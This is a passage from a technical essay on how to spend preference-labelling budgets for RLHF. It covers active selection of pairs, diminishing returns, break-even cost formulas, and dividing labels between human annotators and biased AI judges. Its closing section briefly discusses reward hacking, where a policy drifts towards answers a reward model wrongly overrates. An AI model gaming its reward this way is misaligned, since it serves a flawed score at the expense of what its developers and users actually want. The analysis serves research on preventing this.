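In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, asking for feedback where uncertainty was greatest produced worse DPO models than random choice on all four sets of prompts. Under IPO, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero. Reward models trained this way were better than those trained with random choice on three sets of prompts, though one of those differences was below the study's threshold for significance. They were clearly worse on the fourth. Asghari and colleagues, however, got good results with the same principle.

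The difference probably comes from how the labels are used. DPO trains the policy directly on each labelled pair, teaching it to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Two mediocre answers therefore make a poor training example, however uncertain the outcome of the comparison was.

In Google DeepMind's method, the labels train a reward model, which can then score any number of unlabelled answers. Only a quarter of the pairs used to update the policy were labelled. Most of the rest paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers. The method therefore collects labels on uncertain pairs and trains the policy mainly on clear ones, while a DPO developer has to use the same pairs for both labelling and training.

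This also qualifies the advice from fixed-pool experiments to avoid lopsided pairs. A reward model learns little from a label that is easy to predict, but the pair may still be a good example for DPO. Buying such labels can also reveal where the reward model is confident but wrong.

A method that uses a reward model can still ask about the wrong uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for a method that makes the policy favour answers whose scores might be high. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The method measures each answer's score relative to a reference, which in the simplest case is the first answer.

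At the start, the method doesn't know how the second and third answers compare with the first, so the policy favours them. But it draws both answers for each question from that same policy. The annotator keeps comparing the second answer with the third, and the uncertainty about the first never shrinks. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays well below the best one for up to

exp(R/β) / 2

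rounds, where R is the largest possible score and β is the price of drifting from the starting model. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference model can fail too. If the reference model is poor, the new answer almost always wins and the label reveals little. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the answer to beat improves during training. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only for a single prompt with a limited set of answers. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* presents another method that avoids this delay. The problem is most serious for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are heavily one-sided.

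No person labelled any of the pairs in the four experimental studies, so it is unknown how large the gains would be with paid annotators. The AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human judgements only about 63% of the time on one benchmark.

| Study and rule | Baseline | Source of labels | Gain | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues, greatest variance | Offline training on random pairs | Simulator | More than 10 times | Includes the gain from online updating |
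| Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling | Random pairs from the same model | Simulator | About 10 times | The language model stayed fixed |
| Oh and colleagues, high entropy and large margin | Random on-policy pairs | Reward models and AI judges | No consistent gain | The rule did not use a reward model's uncertainty |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, large quality gap | Random pairs from 30 models | AI judge | At least 6 times for DPO, about 1.5 times for reward models | The pool must include weak answers |
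| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, greatest uncertainty | Random pairs from 30 models | AI judge | Worse than random for DPO, mixed for reward models | The rule favoured erratic small models |

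## Diminishing returns and the break-even point

Choosing what to label has its own costs, so a selective method can halve the number of labels a developer needs and still lose money. It can also save money without making the final model noticeably better, because each additional label improves a reward model less than the one before. The value of needing fewer labels therefore depends on the price of a label and how many the developer already has.

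### Each label buys less

A common description of learning from data is a power law with a floor:

error(n) = floor + a n^(−b).

Here n is the number of randomly chosen labels, and the floor is the error that would remain however many labels the developer bought. The rest of the error is reducible. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels, which is 4 times if b = 0.5 and 16 times if b = 0.25.

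Suppose the floor is 25%, a = 10 and b = 0.5. With a twofold gain, n selected labels reduce error as much as 2n random ones, so the reducible error is lower than with n random labels by 1 − 2^(−0.5), or about 29%.

| Labels | Error, random choice | Error, twofold gain | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35.0% | 32.1% | 2.9 |
| 40,000 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 1.5 |
| 160,000 | 27.5% | 26.8% | 0.7 |

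Going from 10,000 to 40,000 random labels lowers the error by 5 points and costs roughly $1 million, at about $34 per additional expert label. Lowering the error another 2.5 points takes 120,000 more labels and costs $4.1 million.

For a developer with a fixed budget, selection adds less extra quality as the budget grows. But if the developer has a fixed quality target instead, selection saves more labels the higher that target is. Matching the quality of 160,000 randomly chosen labels saves 80,000 labels, while matching that of 10,000 saves only 5,000.

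A flat curve also makes the gain hard to measure. At 160,000 labels, a twofold gain raises accuracy by 0.7 points, a difference that many experiments are too small to detect.

### Disagreement sets a ceiling

Part of the error floor comes from disagreement among annotators. If each test label comes from one person, even a reward model that always picks the more popular answer will sometimes be marked wrong, because some annotators prefer the other answer.

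The agreement rate between annotators gives a range for a reward model's best possible accuracy. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. The ideal reward model matches a random annotator with probability q, and two annotators match each other with probability q² + (1 − q)². If every pair has the same q and annotators agree 75% of the time, the best possible accuracy is about 85%. But if people were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would also be 75%, and the best possible accuracy would be only 75%. The range is therefore 75% to 85% when annotators agree 75% of the time, and 60% to 72% when they agree 60% of the time.

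Part of this ceiling comes from testing the reward model against single labels. The ceiling would be higher if the developer compared predictions with the majority vote of several annotators, and a reward model can keep getting better at predicting that majority while its accuracy on single labels barely changes.

The ceiling also affects which questions are worth asking. As labels accumulate, epistemic uncertainty shrinks but aleatoric uncertainty stays, so a growing share of the pairs that still look uncertain resemble the mortgage pair. A rule that picks pairs with predictions close to 50% will waste more and more of its budget on them. BALD should avoid those pairs, but the differences it relies on also shrink.

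### When the pool runs out

A fixed pool also limits the gain from selective labelling. If extra labels never hurt, uniform sampling can match any selective method by labelling the whole pool. In a pool of N pairs, the gain after n selected labels is therefore at most N/n. With 100,000 pairs, the gain can't exceed 2 after 50,000 selected labels or 1.25 after 80,000. Once the whole pool is labelled, both methods have the same labels, so selection has no advantage.

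Suppose only 20,000 of the 100,000 pairs are useful for training the reward model, and a perfect rule selects those first. The first 20,000 labels would then cover five times as many useful pairs as the same number of random labels would on average. Later labels add nothing, so the gain falls to 2.5 times at 40,000 labels and 1.25 times at 80,000. A realistic rule would start with a smaller gain and lose it more gradually.

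Writing new answers keeps the pool from running out. This helps explain how Asghari and colleagues could project a gain that grows with the number of labels, although the curve they used has no lower limit.

### What scaling studies found

Measuring learning curves with paid annotators is slow. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Most scaling studies have therefore used simulated labels or existing data.

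*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label training data for smaller reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, they all improved with more data. Training for one pass on four times as many labels worked substantially better than one pass on the original set, but repeating the original set four times did not help. The paper found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

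The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons supports choosing the first batches at random, but it may not apply to a developer who starts from a reward model already trained on millions of labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did find a formula. They took 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored its choices. The peak score grew with the number of labels M approximately as

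constant + slope × √(ln M).

For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0%, but one based on √M explained only 80.3%. The fit was still about 95% with realistic noise that flipped a third of the labels. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the curve is clearly very flat.

A simple model explains why. Treat the true score of each answer as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of k draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln k) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model their labels reveal nothing about any other answer. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement can't exceed

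σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, this limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 labels, 4.5 for 10,000 and 4.9 for 100,000. At 10,000 labels, a twofold gain would raise the limit by only about 3%.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their scores, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Their model can still be used to estimate roughly how much adaptive choices could matter. Comparing every pair among 141 answers takes 9,870 comparisons, and the best of those answers is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the same number of comparisons, a knockout tournament could find the best of 9,871 answers, which is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. This assumes labels without noise, whereas with real annotators one early mistake could eliminate the best answer.

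### Does more human data keep helping?

Votes on internet forums are a much larger source of human judgements. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the kind of test:

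- When one answer contained a deliberate flaw, the models' errors followed a falling power law at every size.
- When one answer was objectively correct, as in mathematics or coding, only the largest model improved consistently.
- When the test measured the subjective preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data did not help. The errors soon levelled off or even increased.

Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators' disagreements and preferences about style explain the subjective results. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where voters preferred the shorter one. With more data, the models relied less on length, while some test judges still favoured long answers. But correcting for style did not restore the benefit of more data, and the researchers leave the question open.

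They also trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model separately on three existing preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Its accuracy in predicting the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, was 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2%, respectively. The largest dataset had more than a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, but accuracy was only about three points higher. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so size alone may not explain the differences in accuracy. Starting from the forum-trained model raised accuracy with the smallest dataset to 64.9%, which suggests that free votes can replace some purchased labels.

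Money may be better spent on improving labels than on collecting more of them. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs kept helping. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

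The researchers also varied how annotators checked the answers. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding guidance on what a good answer to each question needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also providing search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2 points. These more careful judgements probably take longer, so paying for them leaves less money for selection.

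### A plateau in the final model

The final model can stop improving while the reward model is still getting better. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the two separately in *Does RLHF Scale?*, mostly on reasoning tasks.

For reward models, they used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of labelled solutions per question. Increasing either helped, but for the same total number of solutions, having more questions worked better than having more solutions per question. The labels marked correctness rather than preference, but the result fits Melo and colleagues' finding that repeated prompts waste a budget.

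Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout, but results on mathematics and coding benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. The prompts in this stage need no human labels, so the plateau is evidence of diminishing returns from extra prompts rather than extra labels.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model worse. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of good prompts.

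A better reward model may also help a stronger policy less. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved results on reasoning tests by an average of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

### The break-even condition

To find out whether selection saves money, suppose a developer buys n selected labels. Let

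- c be the price of one more random label,
- h be the price of a selected label divided by the price of a random one,
- s be the cost of selection per label, mostly computing,
- F be the fixed cost of building the selection system, and
- g be the label-efficiency gain.

The developer has to write instructions and recruit annotators under either method, so those costs cancel out. The selected labels cost n(hc + s) + F. Uniform sampling needs gn labels to reach the same quality, which cost gnc. Selection is cheaper when

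gnc > n(hc + s) + F.

Dividing both sides by nc gives the break-even condition:

g > h + s/c + F/(nc).

The table shows the gain needed to break even with illustrative inputs of h = 1.3, s = $1 and F = $20,000. The prices of 41 cents for generalists and $34 for experts are the earlier estimates, which exclude fixed costs.

| Price of a random label | 1,000 selected labels | 10,000 selected labels | 100,000 selected labels |
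|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 421 | 61 | 25 |
| $0.41 | 52 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| $10 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| $34 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| $200 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 10,000 selected labels, BAL-PM's 1.5-fold gain on Reddit summaries would be enough to break even at $34 a label but far too small at 41 cents. The roughly tenfold gains measured with simulated annotators would be enough at both prices if they also occurred with human annotators.

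In a fixed pool, the gain also cannot exceed N/n. At $10 a label, the gain has to exceed 1.6, so 10,000 selected labels can pay for themselves only if the pool contains more than 16,000 pairs.

For cheap labels, most of the threshold comes from the cost of selection. Computing may be a small part of that cost. Even the slow procedure that Oh and colleagues tested used only about three extra minutes of processor time per cycle, or about 19 cents at an assumed $4 an hour. If s were 5 cents instead of $1, the threshold for 10,000 generalist labels would fall only from 8.6 to 6.3, because the system would still cost $20,000. A developer who could reuse an existing system would need a much smaller gain.

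h matters most for expensive labels, because the threshold can never fall below it. If close pairs take only 7% longer to read, as the mouse-tracking experiment suggests, h might be 1.07, and the threshold at $34 would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2. But if selection replaced questions for generalists with questions for experts, h would be about 83.

The same condition applies to other ways of saving labels. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 training pairs built from 16 candidate answers per prompt gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built from two, a fourfold gain. But a reward model picked the best answer. A person would need 15 pairwise comparisons to find the best of 16, so h could be as high as 15.

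Savings equal nc multiplied by the difference between the gain and the threshold, so a small error in the expected gain can change them greatly. With 10,000 selected expert labels, a gain of 2 would save about $209,000 and a gain of 1.5 about $38,000. With no gain (g = 1), the developer would lose about $133,000.

### Waiting, contracts and checking

Selection in rounds can leave annotators idle while the developer retrains the reward model and ranks the next candidates. Suppose 50 annotators each wait half an hour on full pay 20 times. At $14 an hour this costs $7,000, which raises the generalist threshold for 10,000 labels by 1.7. At $150 an hour it costs $75,000 and raises the expert threshold by 0.2. The developer can give annotators other work while they wait, or use fewer, larger rounds, though the uncertainty estimates will then be less up to date.

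If a contract already commits the developer to paying for 10,000 labels, needing only 5,000 doesn't reduce the bill. Any benefit then has to come from better quality, such as the 2.9-point gain in the earlier example. If selected labels cost no more than random ones under the contract, selection would cost $30,000 with the illustrative inputs. Buying another 10,000 random labels would bring the same improvement for about $4,100 from generalists or $342,000 from experts.

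The developer also has to check whether selection is working. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) point out in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that this requires a random sample for comparison, which undermines the purpose of buying fewer labels. Buying 2,000 random labels only to check a method that uses 10,000 selected ones raises the threshold by 0.2. An early test may also mislead, since Lowell and colleagues found that a method's early lead did not always last.

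They also found that the best selection rule varied between datasets. At least one rule beat random choice in 75% of their text-classification comparisons. But a developer has to pick a rule before seeing the results, and individual rules beat random choice only 60.9% of the time.

### Labels for the next model

Developers often keep labels longer than the reward model used to choose which pairs to label. They may replace the model within months but keep the data for years, and pairs that were informative for the old model may not be informative for the new one.

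Lowell and colleagues had three kinds of text classifier select their own training examples from four datasets, then used each classifier's selections to train the other two. The transferred examples beat random ones in only 37.5% of cases. On film reviews, one neural network trained on a fifth of the pool was 67.2% accurate with random examples and 65.1% with examples selected by a simpler classifier.

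Selected examples transferred much better between models in a second task, finding names of people, places and organizations in text. On one dataset, a model scored 73.8 with random examples, 75.5 with examples it had selected itself and 75.4 with examples selected by a different model.

Preference labels may transfer better than the labels for the 2018 classifiers did, because many current reward models start from similar language models, while those classifiers differed greatly in design. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, pairs selected with one model worked well for training another with DPO, but only when the pairs were chosen for large differences in quality.

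Random labels also lose value when a new policy writes different kinds of answers, so the break-even condition depends on whether selected labels lose value faster. Suppose selected labels have a gain of 2 for the current reward model but 0.8 for its successor, and the developer cares equally about both models. The average gain is 1.4, which is too low to break even at $10 a label and just enough at $34.

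## Dividing the work between people and AI judges

An AI judge can label a pair for about a cent, so a developer can now have every pair labelled instead of leaving most unlabelled, then choose which ones a person should also label. A human label that agrees with the AI's changes little, so human labels are useful mainly when they correct the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 20% of pairs. A developer who checks pairs at random pays for five human labels, on average, per mistake found. At the earlier prices of 41 cents per generalist label and $34 per expert label, that is about $2 or $170 per mistake. If the developer can find a group of pairs on which the judge is wrong half the time, the cost falls to 82 cents or $68. But a group where the judge and the human labels disagree that often may consist largely of pairs like the mortgage one, where people also disagree with each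 other and there is no mistake to correct.

### What an AI judgement costs

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human preference label at about $1.30. Their AI-labelled pairs cost 1.94 cents each for summaries and 1.02 cents for general helpfulness, so a human label costs about 130 times as much as an AI-labelled helpfulness pair. The AI price includes writing the prompt and both answers, then having Qwen-3-32B, an open model, compare the answers 32 times in random order. Almost all the money went on judging, but each helpfulness comparison cost only about 0.03 cents.

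The human price is a rough estimate, based on a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 45,000 samples. If a human label cost 41 cents, it would be about 40 times the price of an AI label. An expert label at $34 would be more than 3,000 times the price, although an AI judge for expert work would probably need a more expensive model.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compared human and GPT-5.2 labels for TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of 25,974 comments for $28, or about 0.1 cents each, compared with 8.3 cents for a person. Three of four classifiers did better with GPT-5.2's labels than with all 3,800 human training labels. The paper also tested four rules for choosing which comments people should label, and none reliably beat random choice. Human labels for 530 comments chosen by these rules cost $44.

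Cheap AI labels also have diminishing returns. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three small language models, most of the improvement from AI labels came within the first few hundred dollars. Human labels overtook the best AI-labelled result only on helpfulness, for two of the three models, and at $13,000. However, another AI model judged these results, and it may be biased towards the same kinds of answers as the AI that supplied the labels.

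Combining human and AI labels did not help. With a budget of $13,000, the researchers spent 95% to 99% on human labels and the rest on AI labels. For one model trained on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference answers, while human labels alone won 59% and AI labels alone won 72%. But the researchers did not direct the human labels in these mixtures to pairs that the AI was likely to get wrong. Banerjee and colleagues leave that to future work.

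### Sending likely mistakes to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for an AI judge's mistakes. Their method works in rounds:

1. An AI judge, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The developer subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one and sorts the pairs by this margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A negative margin means that the reward model favours the other answer.
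3. The developer looks for two sharp bends in the sorted curve. Labels above the upper bend are probably right, and those below the lower bend are more likely to be wrong.
4. The most negative labels are so likely to be wrong that the developer reverses them without asking anyone. If the upper bend is at a margin of 2, this applies to margins below −2. People start labelling at −2.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, leaving out some AI labels near the lower bend. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the AI labels don't drown it out. The new model produces new margins for the next round.

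The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

They also trained language models with DPO on the resulting labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

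| Labels used for DPO | Helpful-and-harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels, with 6% or 7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% or 7% chosen human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling. For 100,000 pairs that need experts, it would cut the cost of human labelling from $3.4 million to about $204,000 and add roughly $1,000 for the AI labels.

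Choosing the right pairs was only part of the method's success. In a separate test on the helpful-and-harmless data, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without the repeated human labels and the removal of doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). The random baseline keeps the AI's labels for all the other pairs, including doubtful ones, so comparing the full method with it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing pairs from the benefit of cleaning up the training data.

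The accuracies are also surprisingly high. Banerjee and colleagues cite annotators agreeing only 63% of the time on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, which by the earlier calculation would limit accuracy on single labels to about 75%. The human labels in the RLTHF experiments came from existing datasets and were probably much more consistent, so 6% might not be enough with ordinary annotators.

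### Predicting where a human label helps

A wrong label may do little harm, so a developer may prefer to predict how human labels affect the finished reward model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes one such method, from the Allen Institute for AI.

The researchers started with MultiPref, whose pairs have both human and GPT-4 labels. They made many versions of the dataset with different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, trained a reward model on each, and scored it on RewardBench. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the number of human-labelled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. The formula includes squared terms, so the benefit of human labels on one kind of pair can shrink as more are added.

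Evaluating the formula takes far less computing than training a reward model, so the researchers could simulate many ways of dividing the pairs between people and GPT-4 and pick the one with the highest predicted score. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labelled dataset. Miranda reports similar patterns on three other datasets.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because GPT-4 can handle simple prompts, while very complex ones are as hard for people as for the AI. The result suggests that developers should not simply send the hardest pairs to ordinary annotators.

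Before the method can save any money, fitting its formula requires human and AI labels on the same pairs and many trained reward models, so the method makes most sense if the formula can be reused on new data. The method also measures a human label's value only by its effect on RewardBench, so it wouldn't send pairs to people to correct a fault that the benchmark doesn't test.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a correction more directly, for mathematics and logic problems. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, and its most common answer is used as a provisional label. Training on these labels alone improved the model at first, but wrong labels then reinforced its mistakes until performance collapsed.

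The researchers obtain correct answers for the problems where they would most change the training signal. They can't know in advance which problems those are, so they train small networks on earlier corrections to predict which provisional labels are wrong and which corrections would matter most. They keep the labels that look reliable and discard the remaining doubtful problems. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat training on provisional labels alone.

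### How selection exposes a judge's bias

An AI judge can match people on ordinary data and still mislead a developer who chooses pairs selectively. Suppose people pick the more accurate of two answers 70% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. An AI judge that favours length picks the more accurate answer 80% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter. If ordinary data contain equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judge's average error is

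0.5 × (+10) + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 percentage points.

The AI judge picks the more accurate answer 70% of the time overall, as people do. A reward model that learns only how much weight to give accuracy would score the more accurate answer higher by the correct amount, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Now suppose the reward model is less certain about pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter, so these make up 90% of the selected batch. The average error becomes

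0.1 × (+10) + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 percentage points.

The judge now picks the more accurate answer only 62% of the time, while people labelling the same batch would still have picked it 70% of the time. From the judge's labels, the reward model learns a lead of 0.49, which undervalues accuracy by about 40%. Buying more AI labels in the same proportions would only make the model more certain of this wrong value.

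A stricter check would catch this judge by comparing its predictions with people's choices separately at 60% and at 80%. But a judge that passes can still fail after selection. If it predicts 70% for a group of pairs, people's actual rate might be 80% on coding and 60% on health. The prediction would then be right on average for the whole group, but too high if the developer selected mostly health questions.

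### Choosing pairs with the judge's bias in mind

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, propose a method called Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD). It chooses which pairs the AI judge should label, and combines those labels with a separate sample of human labels. The method assumes that

- people's log-odds of choosing answer A = θ·x, and
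- the judge's log-odds of choosing answer A = θ·x + a·w.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B. The numbers in x describe how the two answers differ, and θ is how much people value each difference. The numbers in w describe features that are associated with the judge's bias, and a is the strength of that bias. A judge's label contains information about both θ and a, so the developer has to separate the two effects.

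If x and w are single numbers, the information that AI labels provide about people's preferences is

I_θ − C²/I_a.

Here I_θ is the information about θ if the developer already knew the bias, I_a is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. Suppose answer A is more accurate in each of four pairs, so x is 1 in all of them. Let w be 1 if A has elaborate formatting and −1 if B does. If each choice is close to 50–50, every label contributes 0.25 to both I_θ and I_a, so each equals 1.

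If A has the elaborate formatting in all four pairs, C is also 1 and the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The judge's choices then don't show whether accuracy or formatting explains them. If A has it in only two pairs, the overlap cancels, so C is 0 and the labels provide the full 1 unit of information. A rule that ignores the judge's bias would rate the two batches as equally good.

NAOD uses this idea in four steps:

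1. From earlier pairs with both human and AI labels, the developer learns which features go with the judge's bias.
2. The developer estimates how much each candidate's AI label would reveal about people's preferences after allowing for that bias. Preferences that affect the final policy more count for more.
3. An optimization algorithm picks the whole batch together, before the judge labels any of it.
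4. The developer estimates people's preferences and the judge's bias jointly from the new AI labels and the separate human labels.

Du and colleagues tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges. They combined five human budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, with three AI budgets, from 256 to 1,024, and repeated each of the 15 combinations on 15 random splits of the data. They measured policy regret, which is how far a policy based on the learned preferences falls short of the best one. They used a model fitted to separate human data as a proxy for people's true preferences.

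| Rule for choosing pairs | Policy regret, in thousandths | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Closeness to 50% | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design that ignores the judge's bias when choosing | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 18.9% lower than that of ordinary D-optimal design and 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, which used the same joint estimate in the last step. Choosing pairs close to 50% was much worse than choosing at random. Apart from that rule, the methods differed very little in accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no reason to use NAOD.

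NAOD had lower regret than the matched design in all 15 budget combinations, but for a fixed number of human labels, its advantage shrank as AI labels increased. This limits its economic value, because 1,024 AI labels at a cent each cost only about $10 and a developer could easily buy more. The experiment also used a simple model, with two numbers for people's preferences and two for the judge's bias, and the researchers did not train a language model on the results.

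The method also needs plenty of earlier data to learn the bias. Du and colleagues used 8,575 comparisons with both human and AI labels for this, which they did not count in the budgets. Chatbot Arena's users voted for free, but buying that many human labels would cost about $3,500 at 41 cents each, or about $292,000 at $34 each. In a simulation, NAOD did worse than the matched design when there was too little earlier data, and did better only when there were about twice as many earlier examples as new AI labels.

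### Correct answers or comparisons

People can also give the correct answer instead of a comparison, which usually costs more. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between the two kinds of feedback. In their setting, two AI models each make a prediction at no charge, such as how polite a message is on a scale from 1 to 25. A person can say which prediction is closer to the truth, or give the true score, which also reveals which prediction was closer.

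Some correct answers are provably necessary whenever they contain information the comparisons lack. For example, if both models rate blunt messages five points too high, comparing their predictions won't reveal the size of the error. In such cases, the variance of the final estimate grows without limit as the share of correct answers approaches zero.

Whether comparisons are also worth buying depends on price. Let G be the information a correct answer adds to the free predictions, and g the information a comparison adds. The best budget includes some comparisons if

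price of a correct answer / price of a comparison > G/g.

If a correct answer adds 10 units of information and a comparison adds 2, the developer should buy some comparisons once a correct answer costs more than five times as much as a comparison.

Dong and colleagues tested their method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 online requests. They used human politeness scores and predictions from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. For the same budget, a mixture of scores and comparisons gave a more precise estimate than scores alone. But the researchers derived the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons contained none of the mistakes a hurried annotator would make. The study also did not train a reward model, so its price rule is only a guide for RLHF.

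### When the judge and the reward model share a bias

Routing by uncertainty works best when an AI judge's mistakes are irregular. A reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn a consistent bias as if it were a real preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports such a bias towards markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 50% and 63% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did on average.

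Suppose a judge with this bias labels a whole dataset for RLTHF. The reward model learns to score formatted answers highly, so a bad answer with neat bullet points can beat a good plain one by a large margin. The label for that pair then appears to be among the most reliable, so no person checks it. In the few cases where the judge correctly chose the plain answer, the margin may be so negative that the developer automatically reverses the correct label.

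In RLTHF, people check some of the labels that look reliable, but they review less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. If the bias had corrupted 2% of the reliable-looking labels, reviewers would find about two mistakes at most, which a developer could easily attribute to ordinary disagreement.

Using an ensemble of reward models wouldn't solve the problem, because all of them would learn the same bias from the same labels. Asking the judge 32 times wouldn't either, since repeated votes reduce random variation but leave the bias in place. Different judges help only if they make different mistakes. Under a standard statistical formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

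n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes.

In the TikTok study, AI judges from two different companies made the same error. Both marked more comments about border control as hostile to immigrants than people did, GPT-5.2 by 49 percentage points and Qwen3.5 by 55. A developer who sent people only the comments on which the two models disagreed would have missed many of these mistakes. The mistakes had almost no effect on overall accuracy because so few comments were about border control.

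AI labels also made the trained classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Part of the increase may come from the larger number of AI labels, about 25,000 compared with 3,800 human ones. A developer who sent only low-confidence cases to people would therefore find a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

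## Errors the reward model is confident about

A reward model can rank a pair wrongly while appearing certain, as all five models did with pair C in the earlier example. A rule that prioritises uncertain pairs will rarely select such an error for labelling. The error may also do more damage than most, because it can lead to reward hacking. Uncertainty-guided querying could therefore direct the labelling budget away from the errors that matter most for safety.

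This argument applies to only some errors. *CAMEL* (2026) examined a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions on about 80,000 preference pairs and found that the errors were concentrated at low confidence. Labeling an uncertain pair is therefore more likely to correct a mistake than labeling a random one. How much the argument matters depends on how many high-confidence errors remain and whether training encounters them.

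*RewardUQ* measures the first of these with the confident false rate, which is 2% for the earlier example of 20 confident mistakes in 1,000 pairs. This average over a fixed test set can understate how often such mistakes occur in training, because the policy moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates.

### Shared and individual errors

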